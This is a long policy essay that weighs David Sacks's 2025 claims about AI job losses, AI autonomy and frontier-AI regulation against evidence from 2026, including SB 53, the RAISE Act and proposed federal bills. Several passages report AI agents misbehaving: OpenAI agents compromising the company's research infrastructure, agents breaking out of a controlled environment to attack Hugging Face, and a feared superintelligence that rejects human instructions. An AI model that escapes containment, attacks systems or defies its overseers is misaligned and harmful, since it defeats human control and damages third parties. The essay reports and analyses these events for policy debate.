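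Companies were hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them. This doesn't fit well with the truism Sacks quoted, that you won't lose your job to AI but to "someone who uses AI better than you". Few people in the study seem to have lost a job to either, and the truism leaves out graduates who aren't hired in the first place. The payroll records also don't show which individuals use AI well, so they can't be used to test whether skilled users are replacing other workers.

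A rougher test by occupation is possible. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do, separating requests to do a task from requests for help with one. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly helped, especially for experienced workers. Sacks's picture of people and AI working together therefore describes part of the labour market quite well.

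The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. Education is the most serious complication. Before adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of workers with college degrees halves that to 9 points, and also adjusting for remote work and interest rates reduces it to 8, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Education may explain the gap instead of AI, or AI may have reduced employment most in jobs held by graduates, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks.

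Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blame working from home instead. A junior employee needs supervision and learns by being near colleagues, so a company whose staff are at home has less reason to hire one. This explanation is hard to separate from AI because the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs exposed to AI. Software developers are near the top of both rankings and electricians near the bottom, and the correlation between the rankings is 0.77.

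Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia up to 2025. When they considered AI and remote work separately, a large increase in exposure to either predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of hires going to junior workers. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often too small to detect. They also found that firms and regions that advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

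Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the same explanation on their own data, using a measure of remote work that Lambert and Schindler supplied. The 18-point gap shrank only to 15 points. The two teams may disagree partly because they measured different things. The Stanford study compares how many young people work in different occupations, whereas Lambert and Schindler study how hiring within an occupation divides between junior and senior people. Lambert and Schindler's data also ends in 2025, so it misses a period in which the Stanford gap kept widening and companies had much better AI.

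Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, also favours remote work as an explanation. According to Temple University (2026), he found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earn less than other new workers, but he found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

Lambert and Schindler say they have not ruled out strong effects of AI on the labour market. Nobody has found the general collapse in employment that Sacks dismissed. On the evidence to mid-2026 he was right about that, but many of the predictions he dismissed were about later years. Amodei warned specifically about entry-level office jobs. A 19% shortfall is far less than the half he feared, and AI may have caused only some of it, but it has appeared among the workers he was worried about.

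### How much direction AI still needs

Sacks wrote that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objective function. Whether that was true depends on what counts as a goal. Suppose people at a company set the goal of training a better model, and the training run keeps crashing. An AI agent asked to fix the crashes might choose its own subgoals, such as reading the error logs and restarting the run without a chip it suspects is faulty. Someone would still have to check whether the chip caused the crashes.

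Sacks was right about final goals, and his claim was still largely true a year later. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that works on clearly specified research problems under human direction and can do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a model.

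OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weaker evidence of human direction than it seems, because OpenAI measured the amount of text, and an agent can write thousands of lines of code to carry out a decision that fits in one sentence.

"Zero" was already wrong for subgoals in August 2025. GPT-5 could complete about half of METR's tasks that take a skilled person two or three hours, which requires deciding what to do next many times. By 2026, agents were also choosing steps that their makers didn't want. In July of that year, for example, OpenAI discovered that some of its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

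Sacks's remarks about prompting and checking have held up better. OpenAI found that, in the six months before its report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure excludes failed tasks, so it doesn't show how often human help was not enough. It also counts a quick correction the same as a complete change of plan. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded and estimated their length, and OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

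But agents finished a substantial minority of those half-day and full-day tasks without any intervention, and success rates generally rose between January and July. One OpenAI team has stopped holding sessions to help researchers fix their experiments because agents now handle so much of the troubleshooting.

People also have less time to supervise each hour of agent work. Until June, agents worked fewer total hours than OpenAI's research staff. By mid-August, the staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Even a researcher who only supervised would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work (8 hours divided by 24.8). That is hard to reconcile with Sacks's description of models that people must prompt heavily, check and prompt again, unless people now do much of the checking only at the end or agents check each other's work.

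OpenAI wants to go further and build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. People might still decide that they want better AI, but the system would take over much of the decision-making as well as the research work, so they would no longer be at both ends of the work in the way Srinivasan described.

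Sacks inferred from the need for human direction that fears for jobs were exaggerated. The OpenAI figures show why this does not follow. If one person can direct three agents, a company can get the same work done with fewer people, or employ just as many and do far more. Which happens depends on how much more work the company wants done. Even if AI needs human direction for decades, that need alone would not determine whether companies employ fewer people.

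## Whether the absence of a takeoff weakens the case for frontier rules

Frontier rules are laws that place safety, disclosure or audit duties on the developers of frontier models. Sacks did not mention them in his August 2025 post, but he was the White House's adviser on AI and opposed most of them, so readers could easily take the post as an argument against them too. That argument would be that people want frontier rules because they fear a fast takeoff, and since none has come, the rules have no basis.

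Sacks does not seem to have argued explicitly that the absence of a takeoff weakens the case for frontier rules. Krishnan came closer when he called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Sacks has mostly opposed frontier rules for other reasons, and even before GPT-5 came out, he was suspicious of the people who wanted them.

### How Sacks linked fear of AI to regulation

On the *All-In* podcast in May 2025, Sacks said superintelligence beyond human control and widespread job loss were "legitimate things to worry about", but he objected that people were hyping them "to a level that there's simply no evidence for". He also suspected Anthropic had an agenda. The quotations appear in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that praises his foresight. On another podcast that year, according to the automated summary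 in StationLM's *Replay 2025*, he said the real risk was Orwellian control of information, not a Terminator-style superintelligence.

California's governor signed SB 53, a frontier AI law that Anthropic had endorsed, on 29 September 2025. Two weeks later, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about being both optimistic about technology and afraid of AI. In October, Sacks replied that Anthropic was pursuing "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to a company's own advantage (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He held the company chiefly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

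That accusation does not depend on whether a takeoff is coming, because a company can use a real danger to win favourable rules as easily as an imaginary one.

In November, Sacks called the people who fund work on AI risk the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Part of that movement prioritizes preventing human extinction. Sacks also cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He blamed the difference on "propaganda money".

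Open Philanthropy, by far the largest donor on Weiss-Blatt's list, replied that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, raised a more damaging objection, that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the billionaires mostly talk about something else. If he is right, the donations can't explain much of the gap between the two countries. Knowing who paid for an argument also doesn't settle whether it is true.

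At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Sacks said that a "fit of pessimism" and 1,200 different state AI laws could cause the United States to lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). By August he was calling the federal regulator he feared a "DMV for AI", after the Department of Motor Vehicles, where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected models to wait in long queues for testing and approval while China imposed no such constraints (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

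### Policies older than GPT-5

Mowshowitz pointed out in his "Reverse DeepSeek Moment" post that the administration wanted to sell American AI chips widely and regulate lightly before OpenAI launched GPT-5. The launch therefore can't have caused either policy. One of his examples was the agreement to supply chips to the United Arab Emirates, which Trump announced in May 2025.

Chip sales to China followed a similar course. Nvidia said in July 2025 that the US government would again let it sell the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier export limits. The terms became public within days of the GPT-5 launch. The government would take 15% of the revenue from these sales and from some sales by Nvidia's rival AMD. *AI #129* objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

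The timing of the fights over regulation also supports Mowshowitz. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the first day of his term. Republicans then proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, more than five weeks before GPT-5 came out.

His point doesn't cover later decisions. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. A belief that AGI had receded could have made the order easier to sign, but the administration had wanted the same thing in the spring, so the belief explains little.

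### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover

The argument's first premise is that frontier rules rest on fear of a fast takeoff, and this is easy to check against the two main state laws.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law is about "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of these things:

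- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Large developers have to publish a plan for assessing and reducing these risks, including the risks from models they use only internally, and a report with each new frontier model. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require officials to approve models or let anyone block a release.

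New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It covered the same kinds of weapon, as well as crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. It would also have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the rest close to California's law. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

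Neither law mentions a takeoff, and none of these harms requires one. To help someone build a biological weapon, a model needs to know enough biology, but it doesn't need to be improving itself, and its maker doesn't need to be ahead of competitors. Close competition may even increase this danger. If five companies each had an independent 2% chance per year of releasing such a model, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be nearly 10% (1 − 0.98^5).

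The deadlines also suggest that legislators were not planning for a fast takeoff. A company has 15 days to report that it has lost control of a model. At the pace *AI 2027* gives for August 2027, those 15 days would bring as much progress as 150 to 375 ordinary days. A legislator planning for that scenario would be unlikely to allow so much time.

Evading control is the item on California's list closest to what Sacks calls doom. An AI could evade control without being superintelligent, but it would probably have to be very capable to kill 50 people that way. Evidence against a takeoff therefore weakens the case for the law somewhat. In an earlier example with invented numbers, the close match between models cut the probability of a runaway AI from 20% to 8.6%, a drop of 57%. If half of a law's benefit came from its chance of preventing a disaster with a runaway AI, and half from its effect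 on ordinary attacks and accidents, that drop would reduce the law's value by about 29%. A law that was barely justified before might then no longer be justified, but most supporters of SB 53 would have no reason to change their minds.

### Bills that do try to limit speed

The premise fits some bills from late 2026 better. By December, Congress had three serious frontier bills before it, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

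| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Main approach | Limits on the pace of AI progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force in California | Published safety plans, incident reports | No |
| RAISE Act | In force in New York from January 2027 | Similar, with faster incident reports | No |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | House bill | Independent evaluators, no binding federal safety standards | No |
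| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Approval before each release | No |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes |

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. It would let a federal agency cap how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a minimum level of human oversight, so the agency could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed something similar on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he suggested a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

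A speed limit is useful only if it comes before AI starts to speed up its own development, so its supporters can't wait for a takeoff to confirm their view. Someone who is sure that this acceleration will never happen has no reason to support a limit. The relevant question is whether AI has started to accelerate research. METR's report on Anthropic is uncertain but suggests that it has, and the absence of a takeoff in the summer of 2025 is much weaker evidence on that question.

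### Compliance costs and who writes the rules

Sacks's other arguments do not depend on the takeoff argument. The most specific one concerns the threshold in a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating in October 2026, which treated models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. Sacks said on 30 November that this was about 100 times below the level of the leading models, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. Smaller developers would have to pay for safeguards that big companies can afford more easily.

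He has a point, and it gets stronger over time because computing power tends to get cheaper. If the amount a startup could afford doubled every year, a startup that trains models with 10^25 operations today would pass 10^26 in a little over three years. A fixed threshold that covers only the frontier now will eventually cover ordinary companies. Legislators can deal with this by raising the threshold regularly or by adding a revenue test, as California did for its main duties. The argument is therefore much stronger against a badly drafted rule than against frontier rules in general.

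The accusation of capture is harder to assess. On *All-In* in August, Sacks said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were behind a plan for an AI version of FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports his fear that such a body's standards would start as voluntary, become mandatory and eventually put open models at a disadvantage. Open models are hard to regulate because developers can't recall them once people have downloaded them. A regulator who wants to prevent misuse therefore has to act before release, which Sacks opposes.

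Amodei answered that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, and he pointed to exemptions for companies with low revenue or small training budgets. Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, added that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000. That is evidence against the claim that regulation always kills competition, but it is a weaker answer to the concern about a queue for safety tests, because restaurants don't need a test for every new dish.

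Some of the strongest evidence for Sacks's suspicion came from people who want tougher rules. When Politico published Anthropic's draft bill in October, Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill looked like business interests winning out over safety. Mowshowitz objected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (TheZvi) that the draft would override important state laws and offer little enforcement in return. He thought Anthropic was more worried that the government would enforce rules against it than that the government would be unable to enforce rules against everyone.

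Sacks and his opponents both suspected Anthropic of serving itself, but he thought the bill did too much and they thought it did too little. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) accuses the whole industry of welcoming only the regulation it has designed. If that is true, legislators should still write rules, but without copying the industry's drafts.

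### The patchwork of state laws

Companies that sell across the country may face a different law in every state. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, close to the 1,200 laws Sacks mentioned at Davos, but the states enacted only 131 of them. Sacks said "if we have" 1,200 laws, so he was describing a fear, though listeners could easily have taken it for a count.

CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the whole estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

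Most state AI bills have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The frontier laws are few and similar, since New York largely followed California. Utah's HB 286 used the same computing threshold of 10^26 operations, placed the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million, and gave companies the same 15 days to report incidents. It would also have required child-protection plans for popular chatbots. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later joined 202 other state lawmakers in opposing a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws.

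A patchwork of state laws is a good reason to want one national law, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". But Sacks also opposes a federal agency that would test and approve models, so his positions leave room for little more than a light national standard. By contrast, none of the three new bills would override stronger state laws.

### China

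Sacks's argument about China is strongest if America's lead is small. In June 2026 he put the lead at six to nine months (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). He has also compared Amodei's plan to the agencies that approve drugs and aircraft, which he says take years, and a delay that long would erase the lead.

The effect of a shorter delay depends heavily on what the company has to stop doing. If it waits a month for permission to release a model but continues its research, its products come out a month late, and the delay doesn't grow with each new model. Amodei's proposed waiting period could slow a company more because it applies to development. Suppose a company normally produces a new generation every six months and, in the worst case, makes no progress during a three-month wait for each one. It would then produce four generations in three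 years instead of six. That would be a serious handicap against a Chinese competitor that didn't have to wait, unless China agreed to a similar limit, which Sacks considers very unlikely.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose neither kind of delay, since a company can release a model the day it publishes its report. The argument about China therefore counts heavily against some of the federal proposals and only slightly against the laws states have passed. Kahn also notes that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling data and identifying AI-generated content, though those rules don't require testing models for dangerous abilities.

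Sacks told the radio host Hugh Hewitt that it is hard to catch up once you fall behind in AI. In August 2025 he had thought the companies' constant leapfrogging showed that no lead was safe. Both claims can be true, because he was talking to Hewitt partly about ecosystems. A country whose chips and models everyone builds on may keep its customers even after a rival makes something better. But if the worry is which country has the most capable model, the leapfrogging suggests that America could recover from a short delay.

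The same idea about ecosystems explains why someone worried about China might sell it chips, since Chinese developers who depend on American chips help an American company stay dominant. Mowshowitz thinks this gets the priorities backwards, because the country that owns and uses the computing power benefits from it regardless of who made the chips. He attributes the delay of DeepSeek's next models to pressure from the Chinese government to use Huawei's chips. If he is right, selling Nvidia chips to China could shrink America's lead more than a disclosure law would.

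Congress was moving towards his view by the end of 2026, for reasons that had little to do with AGI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. According to the roundup, she had been an executive at a major Nvidia customer already accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Members of both parties then pushed for tighter export controls.

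### Censorship and the power to block models

Sacks's oldest political worry, which he also raised in the August 2025 post, is that officials will use AI companies to control what people can say. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, he predicted a federal department of AI that would have to approve every frontier model. He said officials would demand changes in the name of fighting misinformation, leading to a "surveillance and censorship state". Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) quotes the remarks and points out that Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect for Michigan, had campaigned for an agency that could block releases.

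SB 53 and the RAISE Act give officials very little power to pressure AI companies. They define harm by deaths, injuries and financial damage, and they don't let anyone reject a model. An agency with broad power over releases would be more dangerous, because a company waiting for approval has a strong incentive to please the people who grant it, even on matters the law doesn't cover. Limiting the agency to a short list of physical and financial harms and letting companies appeal to a court would reduce that risk. Senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that included such an appeal.

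The government has already blocked models without a frontier law. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone. The company says it got about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics. Sacks defended the administration the next day, saying that "the ball is in Anthropic's court".

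That is hard to reconcile with his fear of officials who can hold back a model until its maker satisfies them. A written law that states the grounds for holding back a model and allows an appeal would restrain officials more than the arrangement he defended, even if, as he could argue, national security is a narrower ground than misinformation. Charlie Bullock, whom TheZvi quotes, makes a related point in Anthropic's favour, suggesting that it might be sensible to leave emergency shutdown powers weak if you don't trust the president to use them responsibly.

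### Dangerous AI without a takeoff

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 AI agents involved had joined the attack. SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and this was one, although nothing public suggests damage anywhere near the law's threshold. The attack required neither a superintelligence nor a company far ahead of its competitors.

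A few weeks later OpenAI said that Astra, a model it had not yet released and that had played no part in the breach, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own safety framework. It confirmed the designation on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI was giving up sales by restricting Astra, which makes publicity a less convincing explanation here, though companies do sometimes exaggerate what their products can do, as Sacks often complains. According to Moriarty, Sacks himself had described Anthropic's Mythos in June as "at the level of a cyber weapon".

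Sacks, by contrast, concluded from the summer that AI companies needed no new regulation to slow down. OpenAI had paused parts of its training for two weeks after the breach, though no law required it to. When Amodei and Altman called for the industry to "pace the frontier" in September, Sacks told them to "go ahead". Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate* quotes his argument that customers already punish unpredictable models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, adds that he rejected an approval process that would replace product liability and accused the companies of wanting an antitrust exemption so that they could form a cartel.

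Liability is a serious alternative because it doesn't make companies wait for approval or require an agency, and it lets them find the cheapest way to be careful. The European Union also relies on it, and from 9 December 2026 its strict liability rules for products cover software, so a victim needn't prove negligence. The strongest federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, includes a version of what Sacks wants. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

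But a company can't pay out more than it has. A developer worth $1 billion loses no more by causing $50 billion of damage than by causing $1 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so it could pay for a great deal of damage. Liability would do less to restrain the smaller developers that Sacks wants to spare from regulation. Courts also award damages only after the harm is done, so people who think an AI disaster might be irreversible can't reasonably rely on them. Sacks's claim about takeoff does support his policy here, because people who expect AI disasters to be limited and recoverable can reasonably leave them to the courts.

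The administration chose a voluntary accord over either passing a law or leaving companies alone. Trump and six technology companies signed it on 29 September, and it covers what the White House now calls "Super Intelligence". The Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) describes the accord as a 308-word text under which companies should follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

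The accord soon became somewhat more demanding. By early December the White House's Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues go further, saying that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. The administration had found reasons to supervise frontier models even though no takeoff had happened by then and it had spent most of two years opposing such rules.

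### Sacks's position at the end of 2026

Sacks does not seem to have publicly defended or withdrawn the August 2025 post. He still thinks people exaggerate the danger, as his remark about "a panic" in a September interview with CBS News showed. In the same interview, he said developers were responsible for making their products safe.

Sacks has made some concessions on regulation. On 17 October he wrote that some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). His complaint on 30 November about the computing threshold fits that position, because he wouldn't need to argue about where the frontier begins if he thought frontier rules had no basis at all.

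His description of the market has also changed. In August 2025 he praised five companies for competing at the frontier. In September 2026 he told OpenAI and Anthropic that they were setting the frontier, and the post, as reproduced in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), also contains the word "duopoly". He was arguing that the two companies could slow down by themselves, so he had a reason to play down the others. But if two companies can set the pace for everyone, the balance of power he welcomed in 2025 involves fewer companies than he suggested.

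Sacks now talks about superintelligence as something to plan for. In November he said that AI censorship would be "infinitely more powerful because we're talking about superintelligence here". The administration had adopted the word as its general term for AI, so this may mean less than it seems to. That explanation fits less well with a remark that circulated on 1 December, in which, according to Freedom Bunker, Sacks described his "biggest worry". He said it seemed "like a recipe for Frankenstein" for a company to train a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions.

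In his August 2025 post, Sacks feared what people would do with AI. An AI that refuses to obey its makers is much closer to what the people he called doomers warned about. He blames Anthropic's way of training its models, so he may believe that other companies can avoid the problem. He can also consistently worry about such an AI while expecting it to arrive gradually.
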